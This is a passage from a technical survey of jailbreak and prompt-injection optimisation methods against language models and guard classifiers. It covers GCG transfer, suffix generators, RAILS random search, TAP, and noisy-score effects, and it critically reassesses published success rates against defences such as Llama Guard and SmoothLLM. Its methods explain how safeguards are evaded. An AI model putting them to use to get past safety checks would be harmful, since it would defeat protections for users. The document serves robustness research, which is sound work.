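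A transfer attack would choose A, which makes the suffix slightly worse on the target. An attacker who scores the shortlist on the target would choose B. Neither attack finds D, the best of the four.

A poor surrogate hurts the attack less when the target model scores the candidates, but it still wastes queries and misses good token swaps. According to *PAL*, success depends on how closely the surrogate's loss approximates the target's. The attack can include fine-tuning the surrogate on the target's outputs to bring the two losses closer.

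Scoring candidates on the target normally requires grey-box access, because an attacker can't compute the loss from output text alone. Some guards return enough information for this. OpenAI's text-moderation-007, a moderation model current in early 2024, returned a score for each category of harm. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* used the sum of these scores as the loss and needed no surrogate.

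### What a suffix needs in order to transfer

For an attack to transfer, the source and target models must share some weakness. *PAL* argues that this is likely because open models resemble one another and because developers have trained many of them on the outputs of the proprietary models that attackers target. The target's tokenizer must also split the suffix into pieces similar to the source's, which it often does even when the vocabularies differ a good deal.

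The suffix must also not be overfitted to its source model. A standard GCG run chooses a suffix using 256,000 evaluations on one model, so the suffix is likely to exploit quirks that no other model has. Leong tested this on closely related models, taking ten prompts with suffixes that fooled one DeBERTa safety classifier and scoring them with four checkpoints (saved versions) from a single training run of the same architecture. The checkpoints rated the attacked prompt as safe in 14 of the 40 cases, an apparent transfer rate of 35%.

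But in 12 of those 14 cases, the checkpoint had rated the prompt as safe before the attack. The suffix changed the verdict in two of the 28 cases (7%) where the checkpoint had first rated the prompt as unsafe. Different tokenizers can't explain this low rate, because the checkpoints share one. The checkpoints also weren't especially resistant to attack, since Leong's joint attack on two of them worked on nearly half of the prompts that both had first rated as unsafe.

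In his other experiments, attacks also weren't more likely to transfer between models of the same family. He collected 49 attacked prompts that the smaller DeBERTa-v3-base classifier rated as safe and compared its scores with those of other classifiers. Text-Moderation, from the same family, disagreed sharply with it on 93.9% of the prompts, and Llama Guard 3, from a different family, on 75.5%. With random suffixes of the same length, Llama Guard disagreed sharply on 12.2%. Four classifiers are too few to rule out an effect of architecture, but an operator can evidently use sharp disagreement between classifiers to detect attacks, at least until an attacker includes the second classifier in the loss.

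Finally, a test of transfer needs a suffix that works on the model it was optimised on. Leong also optimised suffixes on Llama Guard and applied them to GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, but their scores hardly changed. Llama Guard hadn't rated any of the ten prompts as unsafe before the suffixes were added, so there was no successful evasion to transfer.

Newer source models may make this problem worse. In short GCG runs by Tan and colleagues on GPT-OSS-20B, the direct attack succeeded on 4.0% of ordinary harmful requests and 12.3% of harmful coding requests. Most suffixes from such runs would fail on another model because they had failed on the first.

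### From broad to inconsistent transfer

In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported that suffixes optimised on open models also worked on closed ones, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Many people took this to mean that one suffix could jailbreak almost any model.

Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, tested whether optimised strings transfer among 13 open models and found that transfer was inconsistent. Much depended on how developers had trained the models to refuse. Models trained on preferences between answers were extremely hard to jailbreak, even when the researchers optimised strings directly on them. Models fine-tuned on example answers often refused plain harmful requests but were highly susceptible to optimised strings. Most strings optimised on these fine-tuned models also worked on new requests from five different domains, even though transfer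 to other models was inconsistent.

The finding about preference training may partly reflect the attacks of the time. Llama-2-7B-Chat had preference training, but *SlotGCG* (Jeong, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) jailbroke it on 80% of requests by moving the optimised tokens away from the end of the prompt. Plain GCG succeeded on 52%.

The same paper includes one of the more recent tests of transfer. Jeong and colleagues optimised one set of tokens on Vicuna-7B for 50 requests, then applied it to 388 other requests on several models. They tested GCG and three of its refinements this way, with the tokens either in a suffix or spread through the prompt. The table gives the lowest and highest ASR among the four attacks.

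| Model | Tokens in a suffix | Tokens spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B (source) | 63.7–81.2% | 61.3–79.9% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.1–37.9% | 40.5–50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0–0.5% | 0.3–1.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0–1.3% | 0–4.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0–1.6% | 0–6.7% |

The attacks transferred strongly only to GPT-3.5-turbo, although the paper describes strong transfer across models. On the other three targets, every attack failed on at least 93% of requests. GPT-3.5-turbo dates from the same period as Vicuna. Vicuna's developers also fine-tuned it on conversations with ChatGPT, so the two models may share weaknesses for the second reason that *PAL* gives.

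Even the low figures are probably a little high, because only GPT-4 judged whether the attacks succeeded. In the main experiments, human checks reduced plain GCG's attack success rate on Vicuna from 94% to 80%.

### Generators trained on pooled attacks

An attacker can collect suffixes from earlier attacks and train a small model to write more of them, instead of optimising a new suffix for each request. *SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) started with 1,686 suffixes that GCG had produced on three open models: 1,274 from Gemma 2, 299 from Qwen2.5 and 113 from Llama 3.1. Its generator learns to compress each suffix into a vector and reconstruct the suffix from that vector. It can then produce new suffixes from random vectors. The generator never reads the request, so any suffix can accompany any request.

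Training a generator on suffixes pooled from several models is a variant of optimising on several models. Minimising the joint loss searches for one suffix that works on every source model, whereas the generator learns from suffixes that may each work on only one. Patterns that recur across the source models should influence its output more, although three-quarters of the examples came from Gemma.

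The results on GPT-4o look very different from those of Jeong and colleagues. With 100 suffixes per request, the generator had an ASR of 45%. AmpleGCG-Plus, an earlier generator, reached 1% when its training suffixes came from Llama 2 alone and 22% when they also came from Vicuna and Guanaco. A random draw of 100 suffixes from the 1,686 in the pool had an ASR of 32%, so the choice of suffixes to pool probably mattered a lot. The generator's 13-point gain over the pool is less certain because the confidence intervals overlap (24% to 42% for the pool and 36% to 55% for the generator).

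Most of the difference between 45% and the earlier table's 1.8% could come from how successes are counted. Rajput and Subramanyam count a request as a success if any of its 100 suffixes works. If every request were equally easy and the attempts were independent, a success rate of 0.6% per attempt would be enough to reach 45% per request. That rate is within the range that Jeong and colleagues found for a single set of tokens, although the two studies used different requests and judges.

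The effect of retries is clearest on Llama-2-13B-Chat, where Rajput and Subramanyam varied the number of suffixes. The last column shows the result expected if attempts were independent and each succeeded 5% of the time.

| Suffixes per request | Measured ASR | Expected from independent attempts at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 15 | 48% | 54% |
| 25 | 73% | 72% |
| 50 | 84% | 92% |
| 100 | 96% | 99% |

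The match is close enough to suggest that the 96% comes largely from repeated attempts with weak suffixes. This is still a serious weakness in a service that allows 100 attempts, since the generator writes its suffixes in a fraction of a second. It matters much less if the operator blocks users after a few suspicious prompts.

Transfer also depends on how vulnerable the target model is. In the same experiments, ordinary GCG suffixes optimised on Llama-2-13B-Chat succeeded on 22% of requests to that model and 43% of requests to Mistral-7B, which was not used in the optimisation.

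None of the targets in these studies is among the leading models of 2026. Llama 2, Vicuna and GPT-3.5 date from 2023 and GPT-4o from 2024, so the results on them are now mostly of historical interest. Rajput and Subramanyam also tested Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-Small-24B and Olmo-3.1-32B, the last from late 2025, and reached 100% success on all three with 100 suffixes, so age alone doesn't explain the failures on GPT-4o and Gemini. A control with 100 random suffixes would help in interpreting the 100% results. In the experiments with predicted gradients, random suffixes succeeded about 6% of the time on another small open model, and 100 independent attempts at that rate would almost always include a success.

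### What a failed transfer shows

All 50 suffixes that Leong had used to fool DeBERTa failed on Llama Guard 3, although some lowered its estimated probability that the prompt was unsafe, for example from about 0.99 to 0.81. The 95% upper bound on the transfer rate is 7.1%.

That bound applies only to 20-token suffixes produced by 250 steps of GCG on DeBERTa. An attacker using other methods might fool Llama Guard more often. The search that produced the 50 suffixes never computed Llama Guard's loss, so it may have missed many strings that would work.

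A guard is robust if no string within the attacker's reach gets past it. One successful attack therefore disproves robustness, but a failed transfer attack rules out only the strings that the evaluator tried. Suppose an evaluator thinks that a guard is equally likely to be robust or weak, and that a transfer test has a 10% chance of exposing a weak guard. If no attack succeeds, the probability that the guard is robust rises from 50% to only 53%, whereas one real success would reduce it to zero.

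A success is strong evidence only if the suffix caused it. In 12 cases, one of Leong's checkpoints had misjudged the prompt from the start, and without the original scores these would have counted as successes. Even without a suffix, text-moderation-007 failed to flag 197 of the 574 harmful strings in the test set, so an attack with no effect would have appeared to evade it 34% of the time.

A successful transfer attack also shows that an attacker can jailbreak the target without its weights, and perhaps without querying it beforehand. The attack's success rate is a lower bound on what an adaptive attack could achieve, because an adaptive attacker can start with the same suffix.

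### SlotGCG against SafeDecoding and Llama Guard 3

The defence tests in *SlotGCG* fall between transfer and adaptive attacks. The method addresses where in a prompt the optimised tokens should go. Jeong and colleagues inserted five tokens at every possible position in 50 harmful requests, one position at a time, and ran 100 steps of GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The position with the lowest loss was never the end of the prompt, where GCG puts its suffix.

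Running the search at every position would take too long, so SlotGCG estimates the best positions in advance. It inserts a probe token into each gap, runs the model once, and measures how much attention each probe receives from the template tokens just before the model's answer. Attention is the weight that the model gives to one token when it processes another. SlotGCG then divides 20 tokens among the positions in proportion to a score based on this attention, and GCG optimises them with its usual loss.

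This raised plain GCG's average ASR on six undefended models from 66.7% to 80.0%. ASR rose by 20 to 28 points on the three Llama models but did not change on Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5. The next table gives averages over GCG and three refinements for 50 requests, with each apparent success checked by a human. The SmoothLLM row uses six copies of the prompt with 5% of the characters swapped.

| Defence | Tokens in a suffix | Tokens spread out |
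|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM (character swaps) | 40.5% | 92.5% |
| SafeDecoding | 9.0% | 18.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 14.0% | 18.0% |

The spread-out tokens helped greatly against SmoothLLM. Jeong and colleagues explain that when the defence damages some of the tokens, others elsewhere in the prompt can compensate. SafeDecoding and Llama Guard 3 leave the prompt intact, so this advantage doesn't apply, and the gains against them were much smaller.

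For plain GCG, the ASR rose from 8% to 10% under SafeDecoding, a difference of one request, and stayed at 16% under Llama Guard 3. Chance could easily produce a difference this small, since plain GCG's ASR without a defence ranged from 44% to 68% across five random seeds. The largest gain against SafeDecoding was more substantial, from 8% to 26% with a refinement called GCG-Hij.

How much these figures say about the two defences depends on whether the defence was present during the search. The loss seems not to have included it, since the paper describes no gradient or score from either defence. But the defence apparently did affect when the search stopped. A run ends early once GPT-4 judges a response to be harmful. According to Jeong and colleagues, the defence blocked some weak responses before they reached GPT-4, so the search went on and found stronger prompts. This is how they explain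 why some attacks did better with a defence than without one. (The paper's one worked example shows the same prompt before and after the defence, which would also fit an ordinary transfer test.)

If the defence was part of the stopping check, each check gave the attacker another attempt at the defended system. Suppose a run checks 50 different suffixes and each has a 0.4% chance of getting through. If the attempts are independent, the run succeeds 18% of the time, even though the loss did not favour suffixes that beat the defence. Real attempts are far from independent because successive suffixes differ by only one token, but the ASR would still be higher than in a test with one finished suffix per request.

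These attacks are therefore stronger than a single transfer and weaker than an attack with a joint loss. The results show that both defences let some optimised prompts through, but not how many would get through if an attacker included the expert's probabilities or the guard's score in the loss. They are consistent with Leong's zero out of 50 on Llama Guard 3, since his suffixes were optimised on a different classifier and tried only once.

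### Models that use a varying number of layers

A single model can also give an attacker several targets. Some systems save computation by producing an answer from an intermediate layer instead of running the whole network. If the number of layers used changes with demand, a suffix optimised on the full model may be processed by a shallower version of it.

Najmuldeen and Mousavi (2026), in *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models*, added exits after layers 15, 18 and 21 of two 32-layer models. At each exit, a small module turns the intermediate state into token predictions, while the original weights stay fixed. They ran 150 steps of GCG for 50 requests each from HarmBench and AdvBench. The table gives the ASR on HarmBench, then on AdvBench, and omits the two intermediate exits for Llama 2.

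| Exit | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 15 | 4%, 2% | 36%, 46% |
| Layer 18 | 12%, 0% | – |
| Layer 21 | 12%, 12% | – |
| Full model | 28%, 28% | 44%, 54% |

Najmuldeen and Mousavi take the small differences on Llama 2 as a sign that suffixes transfer well to early exits. But they optimised the suffixes separately at each exit, so the experiment measures how easy each exit is to attack directly. They did not test whether a suffix found at full depth would work at layer 15.

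On Llama 3, the early exits may resist attacks partly because they are less capable. At layer 15 the model scored 31% on MMLU, compared with 62% at full depth and 25% for guessing, and a model that weak may struggle to write a harmful answer that satisfies the judge. This explanation is less convincing at layer 18, where the model scored 61% on MMLU but the ASR was still well below the full model's. However, scores on other benchmarks were still lower at layer 18 than at full depth.

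The search was also less successful at layer 15 of Llama 3, where the loss after 150 steps was still about three times as high as on the full model. A longer run might reduce that gap. An attacker with the weights could also look for one suffix that works at every depth by averaging the losses over all the exits, which share a tokenizer and their first 15 layers.

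## Search without gradients

An attacker who searches only by comparing scores doesn't need to know how the parts of a defence fit together, as a joint loss requires, or guess what the private parts do, as a surrogate requires. Suppose the bookshop's assistant now has a guard with its own tokenizer, two models whose predictions it mixes, and a filter on the finished answer. The attacker sends two prompts, gets a score for each based on how close the system came to naming the murderer, and keeps the one with the better score. The procedure is the same however many models contribute to the score and whatever tokenizers they use.

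Requirements 2 and 3 (a gradient that reaches the input and one shared tokenizer) therefore no longer apply. If the score comes from the system's real output, it reflects whatever the guard and the decoder do, which satisfies much of requirement 4. Requirement 5 still matters because a system that behaves differently at each query gives noisy scores.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports successful attacks on many published defences. It describes automated attacks as loops of four steps: propose, score, select and update. GCG is one such loop, and it needs the gradient only for the propose step.

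| Method | Propose | Score | Select and update |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Draw swaps from a gradient shortlist | Loss | Continue from the candidate with the lowest loss |
| Random search | Change tokens at random | Output score | Keep the change if the score improves |
| Evolutionary search | Combine and alter prompts from a pool | Output score or a judge's rating | The best prompts form the next pool |
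| Reinforcement learning | Sample prompts from an attacker model | Reward for the system's answer | Adjust the attacker model so that rewarded prompts become more likely |
| Search with a language model | An attacker model rewrites earlier prompts | A judge's rating | Keep the best prompts and show the attacker model the answers |

Searching without gradients takes more queries. GCG uses one backward pass to narrow 640,000 possible token swaps to 5,120, while a random search draws from all 640,000 and can evaluate a swap only by trying it. The number of tries it needs depends on what the system reveals. A padlock with four dials of ten digits can take 10,000 tries if it only opens or stays shut. If it also showed how many dials were right, 37 tries would always be enough, because the user could set one dial at a time. Tokens interact in ways that dials don't, but a search guided by scores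 likewise needs fewer tries than one guided only by yes-or-no results.

### Random search on output scores

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, used a simple random search. They put each request into a hand-written template and added a 25-token suffix. At each of up to 10,000 steps, they changed a few neighbouring tokens at random and kept the change if it made "Sure" more probable as the first word of the answer.

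On Llama-2-7B-Chat, the template alone had an ASR of 0% on 50 requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. Random search raised this to 50%. Starting each search from a suffix that had already worked on an easier request raised it to 100%. On GPT-4 Turbo, whose interface returned the log-probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens, the ASR rose from 28% with the template alone to 96% with the full method.

These results established that an attacker could do without gradients, but the search accounted for only part of the success. The same method succeeded on only 12% of requests against R2D2, a model trained to withstand GCG. A different template, which included an example of the unwanted behaviour, succeeded on 90% with no search. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), in *TROPT*, later tested the original template on Gemma-3-12B and likewise found that most of the attack's success came from the template and little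 from the optimised tokens. All the models in the 2024 study are now at least two years old.

### RAILS

RAILS, which Nurlanov and colleagues published in January 2026, uses no hand-written template and starts from an arbitrary suffix. At each step it makes 1,024 copies of the suffix, each with a random token swap. It computes the loss of every copy and continues from the copy with the lowest loss, as GCG does. A run on one model takes 400 to 600 steps. The attacker needs only grey-box access, because the loss depends only on output scores.

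#### The prefix-matching loss

GCG's loss gives credit for every token of the target opening, even if the model would never have got that far. RAILS adds a loss that gives no credit after the first mistake. Let $\hat{y}_i$ be the token that greedy decoding produces at position $i$. The loss for the target's $k$-th token is

$$\ell_k = \begin{cases} C & \text{if } \hat{y}_i \ne t_i \text{ for some } i < k \\ -\log p(t_k \mid q, a, t_{<k}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

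with $C = 100$. The search minimises a weighted sum, 90% this loss and 10% the usual one.

Suppose the target is "Sure, here is", counted as three tokens. The table compares two suffixes using invented probabilities. An asterisk marks a token that is not the most probable at its position.

| Suffix | "Sure" | "here" | "is" | Usual loss (average) | Prefix-matching loss (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
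| A | 0.40* | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.38 | 66.97 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.30* | 0.50 | 0.80 | 33.90 |

The usual loss ranks A above B, although with A the model would open with a word other than "Sure" and probably refuse. The prefix-matching loss favours B, which at least makes the model start with "Sure". This loss needs no extra computation, because the forward pass that gives the usual loss also gives the most probable token at each position.

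The jump to $C$ is piecewise constant, so a gradient would not reflect it, but a search that only compares values can still use it. GCG could also use this loss when it evaluates candidates exactly, and choose its shortlist with the usual loss.

#### Choosing from the search history

A low loss on the opening doesn't guarantee a harmful answer, so RAILS stores every suffix it has scored and picks 100 at the end. Half are those with the lowest losses of the whole run, and the rest are the best from randomly chosen steps. Nurlanov and colleagues explain that the lowest-loss suffixes tend to be near-copies of each other, which fail together. Adding the more varied half raised the success rate at this stage from about 78% to 86%.

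RAILS then has the model write a full answer for each of the 100 suffixes, and a classifier judges the answers. Up to 20 suffixes that pass go into the final attack. The search itself uses only output scores, but this last stage uses generated text and a yes-or-no judgement.

#### One loss for several tokenizers

To attack several models at once, RAILS minimises a weighted sum of their losses, each computed with that model's own tokenizer:

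$$\mathcal{L}(a) = \sum_j w_j\, \mathcal{L}_j\bigl(\text{tokenize}_j(q, a)\bigr)$$

The weight $w_j$ is higher for models that still refuse.

#### What the equal-budget comparison shows

Nurlanov and colleagues compared versions of RAILS with GCG on Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each method had 250,000 evaluations and a suffix of 20 tokens.

| Method | ASR |
|---|---|
| Full RAILS | 80% ± 2 |
| Only one prompt in the final attack | 78% ± 3 |
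| Without the prefix-matching loss | 77% ± 1 |
| Core search only | 42% ± 4 |
| GCG | 45% ± 5 |

The core search uses GCG's loss and submits a single suffix, so it differs from GCG mainly in proposing swaps at random. The three-point gap is within the error, so the gradient brought little or no benefit on this model at this budget.

Most of the rise from 42% to 80% must come from choosing among stored candidates. Dropping the prefix-matching loss costs only three points and submitting one prompt costs two. (No row removes the history selection alone, so its exact share is unknown.)

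The table's 80% for random search and 45% for gradients are not directly comparable, because full RAILS uses up to 100 complete answers from the target before the final attack, and GCG in this comparison uses none. Even the 78% for a single prompt refers to a prompt that had already passed a trial on the same model. GCG also scores a quarter of a million suffixes during its search, and an attacker could store them and test 100 in the same way. Nurlanov and colleagues did not run that version, so for now the experiment mainly shows how much an attacker gains by checking real answers instead of relying on the loss.

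The search takes many queries on both Llama 2 and Vicuna. The first success came after an average of 173 steps on Llama 2 (about 177,000 scored prompts) and 12 steps on Vicuna (about 12,000 prompts).

#### Transfer to closed models

Nurlanov and colleagues also optimised suffixes on groups of three open models and applied them to closed ones. The table gives the ASR.

| Target | RAILS | GCG |
|---|---|---|
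| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.9% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.0% | 19.5% |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | 51.2% | 12.5% |

These targets are old: both GPT versions date from November 2023 and Gemini 1.5 from 2024.

The 22.0% on GPT-4 Turbo is also weaker than it looks, because it comes from a different group of models than the other two RAILS figures. Those two come from suffixes optimised on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen, which reached only 12.2% on GPT-4 Turbo, below GCG. The 22.0% comes from suffixes optimised with Llama 3 in place of Llama 2, which did worse on GPT-3.5 Turbo (61.0%) and Gemini (41.5%). An attacker who couldn't test on the target first would not know which group to use.

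The RAILS percentages all correspond to whole numbers of requests out of 41, so 22.0% is nine requests and 12.2% is five. GCG's 53.5% and 12.5% don't fit a total of 41, which suggests they come from a different set of requests. RAILS could also try up to 20 prompts per request. If the tries were independent, a chance of success of about 8.5% per prompt would be enough to reach the 82.9% on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The advantage on Gemini is large enough that it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

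Nurlanov and colleagues credit the mix of tokenizers for the good transfer, but their breakdown only partly supports this. Two of the pairs they tested on Gemini combine different tokenizers. Suffixes from Llama 2 and Qwen reached 46.3%, but those from Vicuna and Qwen reached 34.1%, the same as suffixes from Llama 2 and Vicuna, which share a tokenizer. Qwen's developers also trained it separately from the Llama models, so any benefit from adding it could come from its training as easily as from its tokenizer.

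Suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on the model they were optimised on, but suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better to other models. This fits the idea that a longer suffix gives the search more room to fit quirks of the source model.

### Random search against a guard

Nurlanov and colleagues tested RAILS against a filter that rejects improbable-looking text. With the filter set to block 5% of real user prompts, RAILS had an ASR of 38% on Llama 2, compared with 14% for GCG. They did not test RAILS against a guard model. In *SelfGrader*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) attacked systems with a guard in front, using a random search for suffixes that would make the guard return a verdict of "allowed". The table compares this search with unoptimised, hand-written jailbreaks. Each cell gives the share of prompts that got past the guard, then the share that also obtained a harmful answer.

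| Guard | Hand-written jailbreaks | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 56.2%, 6.1% | 47.1%, 5.7% |
| SelfDefend | 26.0%, 2.1% | 29.2%, 2.3% |
| SelfGrader | 1.3%, 0% | 0%, 0% |

Nearly half the prompts got past Llama Guard, but the main model refused most of those. The search scored prompts only against the guard, so it did not favour prompts that the main model would answer. Attacking the system as a whole requires scoring the final answer, or at least using a score that reflects both the guard and the main model.

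The search also seems to have achieved very little, since its prompts got past the guards about as often as the hand-written ones did, although the two sets may not be directly comparable. That makes the 0% result against SelfGrader, the defence that Zhang and colleagues propose, hard to interpret. SelfGrader has a model grade each prompt from 0 to 100, once for harm and once for harmlessness. It averages over the probabilities of the number tokens, combines the two grades and blocks the prompt if the result is above 50. No single token means "allowed", so if the search was guided by the probability of one token, it was optimising a number that hardly affects the decision. A search could instead lower the combined grade directly.

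### How much gradients help

The experiments with predicted gradients did not establish how much of GCG's success comes from the gradient and how much from trying hundreds of candidates per step. The RAILS comparison suggests that most of it comes from trying candidates, at least on Llama 2.

*May I have your Attention?* (2025) reports a similar result for models fine-tuned to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model has to read, such as an email or a web page. GCG did not do significantly better than a greedy search over random swaps when both used the same starting point and the same number of steps and candidates.

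*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) reports a similar result for agents, models that can use tools such as email and calendars. The attacker's instruction sits in the material the agent reads, with 15 optimised tokens before it and 15 after. An attack succeeds only if the agent carries out the instruction, which the test environment checks directly. On Qwen3-4B, GCG had an ASR of about 25%, while the same program with random proposals reached about 33%. If a task counts as broken when any of four separate runs succeeds, the figures are about 50% and 67%.

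This comparison covers one four-billion-parameter model and two of the study's four task areas. Hofer and colleagues also report that GCG's optimisation was unstable within their 800-step budget, so a better-tuned gradient attack might have come out ahead. The instruction to be carried out was also already stated in plain words, which may make the attack easier to optimise than a jailbreak.

The best evidence that gradients help comes from Ben-Tov and Sharif, who tested 14 search methods on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-4-26B. They used 15 harmful requests with three runs each, and gave every method the same cap on computation, roughly that of one original GCG run. They ranked the methods by the lowest loss each reached. PAL, which modifies how GCG samples candidates, came first with an average rank of about 3. RAL, which is PAL with random numbers in place of the gradient,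 had an average rank of about 5. The difference exceeded the 1.48 needed for significance, so the gradient helped in these tests.

Plain GCG ranked about 4.5, too close to RAL to tell them apart. This may explain why studies that compare GCG with its random counterpart find no difference. A gradient can carry useful information that GCG uses poorly.

| Comparison | With gradients | Random proposals |
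|---|---|---|
| GCG and RAILS core on Llama-2-7B-Chat (ASR) | 45% | 42% |
| GCG and its random version on a Qwen3-4B agent (ASR) | about 25% | about 33% |
| PAL and RAL on four newer models (average rank, lower is better) | about 3 | about 5 |

The ranking by loss agreed closely with a ranking by judged jailbreak success (a correlation of 0.90) and held up at smaller budgets. But ranks don't show how much better one method is than another, and Ben-Tov and Sharif did not tune the methods for each model.

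*Claudini* also suggests that gradients help. It compares 33 published methods, some of them gradient-free, using equal computation for each. Against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open guard model from OpenAI, the three strongest published methods it reports all use gradients: I-GCG with an ASR of 48%, MAC with 40% and TAO with 30%. MAC, which smooths the gradient over several steps, also came second in Ben-Tov and Sharif's ranking. But these methods differ from the gradient-free ones in other ways too, so this comparison isolates the effect of gradients less well than comparing PAL with RAL.

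In *TAO-Attack*, Xu and colleagues report a gain from ranking swaps by the gradient's direction, which would be hard to explain if the direction were pure noise. Cardoso and colleagues generated half of their candidates without the gradient, then checked where those swaps fell in the gradient's ranking. The top of the ranking held more than its share of the improvements, but many helpful swaps ranked far too low to make GCG's shortlist.

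The two sets of results are compatible if the value of a gradient depends on how rare good swaps are. If 1% of all swaps would improve the current suffix, a batch of 512 random candidates contains at least one good swap 99% of the time, and a gradient-based shortlist can only improve on an already adequate choice. If only one swap in 1,000 helps, a random batch contains one 40% of the time. A gradient that doubled the share of good swaps would raise this to 64% and noticeably speed up progress. Gradients should therefore matter more on hard targets and late in a run, where good swaps are probably rarer, although none of these studies tested that directly.

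All the comparisons use single open models, for which the attacker can compute the exact gradient. Against a combined system, the attacker often has a gradient for only one part, or a gradient from a surrogate model, so gradient-guided search probably has a smaller advantage over random proposals.

### Yes-or-no results

A search has much less information to work with when the system returns only a verdict. The simplest method is blind sampling. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) uses a version called RandomToken as a baseline alongside GCG. RandomToken fills a ten-token suffix with random tokens, checks whether the model now gives a wrong answer, and stops if it does. Otherwise it draws ten new random tokens, using nothing from earlier attempts.

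If a random suffix works with probability $p$, blind sampling takes $1/p$ tries on average, or a million tries if one suffix in a million works. Each try takes far less computation than a GCG step, so the study could run many more of them. But blind sampling finds a rare working suffix only by chance, whereas a search guided by scores can build one through small improvements.

If the system is randomised, as SmoothLLM is, an attacker can estimate a score from its verdicts by submitting the same prompt repeatedly and counting how often it gets through. This doesn't work against a deterministic guard, which gives the same verdict every time.

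### Searching with generated text

With black-box access, the attacker sees whole answers and can have another model rate them. PAIR and its extension TAP (Tree of Attacks with Pruning) work this way. Hofer and colleagues adapted TAP to their agents. GPT-5, the attacker model, wrote several injections, and the agent responded to each. GPT-5-mini then rated from 1 to 10 how willing the agent seemed to follow the injected instruction. The search kept up to eight of the best injections, and GPT-5 wrote three revisions of each using the agent's responses. This was repeated for at most five rounds.

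This limits a TAP run to roughly 120 injections, compared with 204,800 evaluations for GCG in the same study. TAP still did better on Qwen3-4B, with an ASR of 44.6% against GCG's 23.0%. A TAP run took 0.6 hours, compared with 1.5 for GCG. On GPT-5, TAP reached 4.5%, while injections that GCG had optimised on open models stayed below 1%.

The search needs few queries because the attacker model has already learned a lot about persuading language models. Relying on that model also limits the search to text it can write without refusing. With GPT-5-mini as the attacker and no special measures against refusals, 37% of runs ended with an empty injection because the model refused the task. When TAP had to find a single injection that worked on many tasks, replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5-mini cut the ASR on Qwen3-4B from 45.2% to 10.7%.

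The ratings are also a weak point. When GPT-5-mini rated an attack on Qwen3-4B as successful, the agent had carried out the instruction only 52% of the time. GPT-5-mini missed none of the real successes, so the search wasted effort on failed injections but didn't discard working ones. A stricter judge could miss real successes, which is worse for the attacker.

Evolutionary search and reinforcement learning can use the same ratings. Evolutionary search needs a pool of prompts at every round, so it takes more queries than a search that follows one prompt. Reinforcement learning uses most of its computation to train the attacker model, and generating new prompts afterwards takes little. Ben-Tov and Sharif note that this training is computationally intensive, so it is worthwhile only for an attacker with many requests to make.

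### The cost of noisy scores

Every method above compares scores, and randomness in the defence makes the comparisons unreliable. Andriushchenko and colleagues had this problem with GPT-4 Turbo. They sent the same query 1,000 times at temperature zero with a fixed random seed, and the log-probability of the first token still varied. Random search became less effective, though it still succeeded on most requests.

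Noise in the scores increases the number of queries an attacker needs to compare two prompts. Suppose the bookshop's system returns the log-probability of the opening, and random variation adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.3 to each reading. The current prompt has a true score of −2.0, and a new, better candidate has −1.9. With one query each, the candidate gets the higher reading only 59% of the time. Averaging reduces the error only with the square root of the number of readings, so to be right 95% of the time, the attacker needs 49 readings of each prompt, or 98 queries for one comparison.

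| Readings per prompt | Queries for one comparison | Chance of keeping the better prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 59% |
| 10 | 20 | 77% |
| 49 | 98 | 95% |

Single readings are even less trustworthy in a large batch. If 512 candidates are all as good as the current prompt, the highest reading will typically be about 0.9 above the true score by luck alone. If the search stores that reading as the score to beat, it will reject nearly every later improvement of 0.1, even though the improvement is real. The attacker can avoid this by measuring the current prompt again at each step.

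Taking 49 readings of all 512 candidates would use 25,088 queries per step. Reading every candidate once and then taking 49 more readings of the best 16 uses only 1,296. The single first reading will eliminate some good candidates, but the remaining 16 are compared fairly.

Verdicts are even noisier. To tell a prompt that gets through 40% of the time from one that gets through 30%, with the same 95% reliability, the attacker needs to try each about 120 times. Hofer and colleagues dealt with this on a small scale by averaging the judge's ratings over repeated trials during the search and testing each finished injection six times.

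RAILS can score 614,400 prompts for a single request, so repeating every query 49 times would take about 30 million queries. A service that limits queries per user or blocks suspicious accounts would stop such an attack long before it finished. An attacker who can run the whole system on their own hardware can fix the random draws, which makes the task much easier.

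## What a failed attack shows about a defence

Papers that propose defences often argue, roughly, that the defence is robust because the standard gradient attack fails or can't be run and no other attack the researchers tried does better. Robey and colleagues came close to this argument when they offered a proof that GCG can't attack SmoothLLM adaptively.

Treating failed attacks as evidence that a defence is robust requires two assumptions, which usually go unstated. One is that the gradient attack would have found a working suffix if one existed. The other is that the researchers' other attacks were about as good as a determined attacker's. Both can be tested by attacking published defences again with more effort, as several groups have done.

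### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when gradients are absent or misleading even though successful attacks exist. Some designers cause it on purpose, but computer arithmetic can also cause it by accident.

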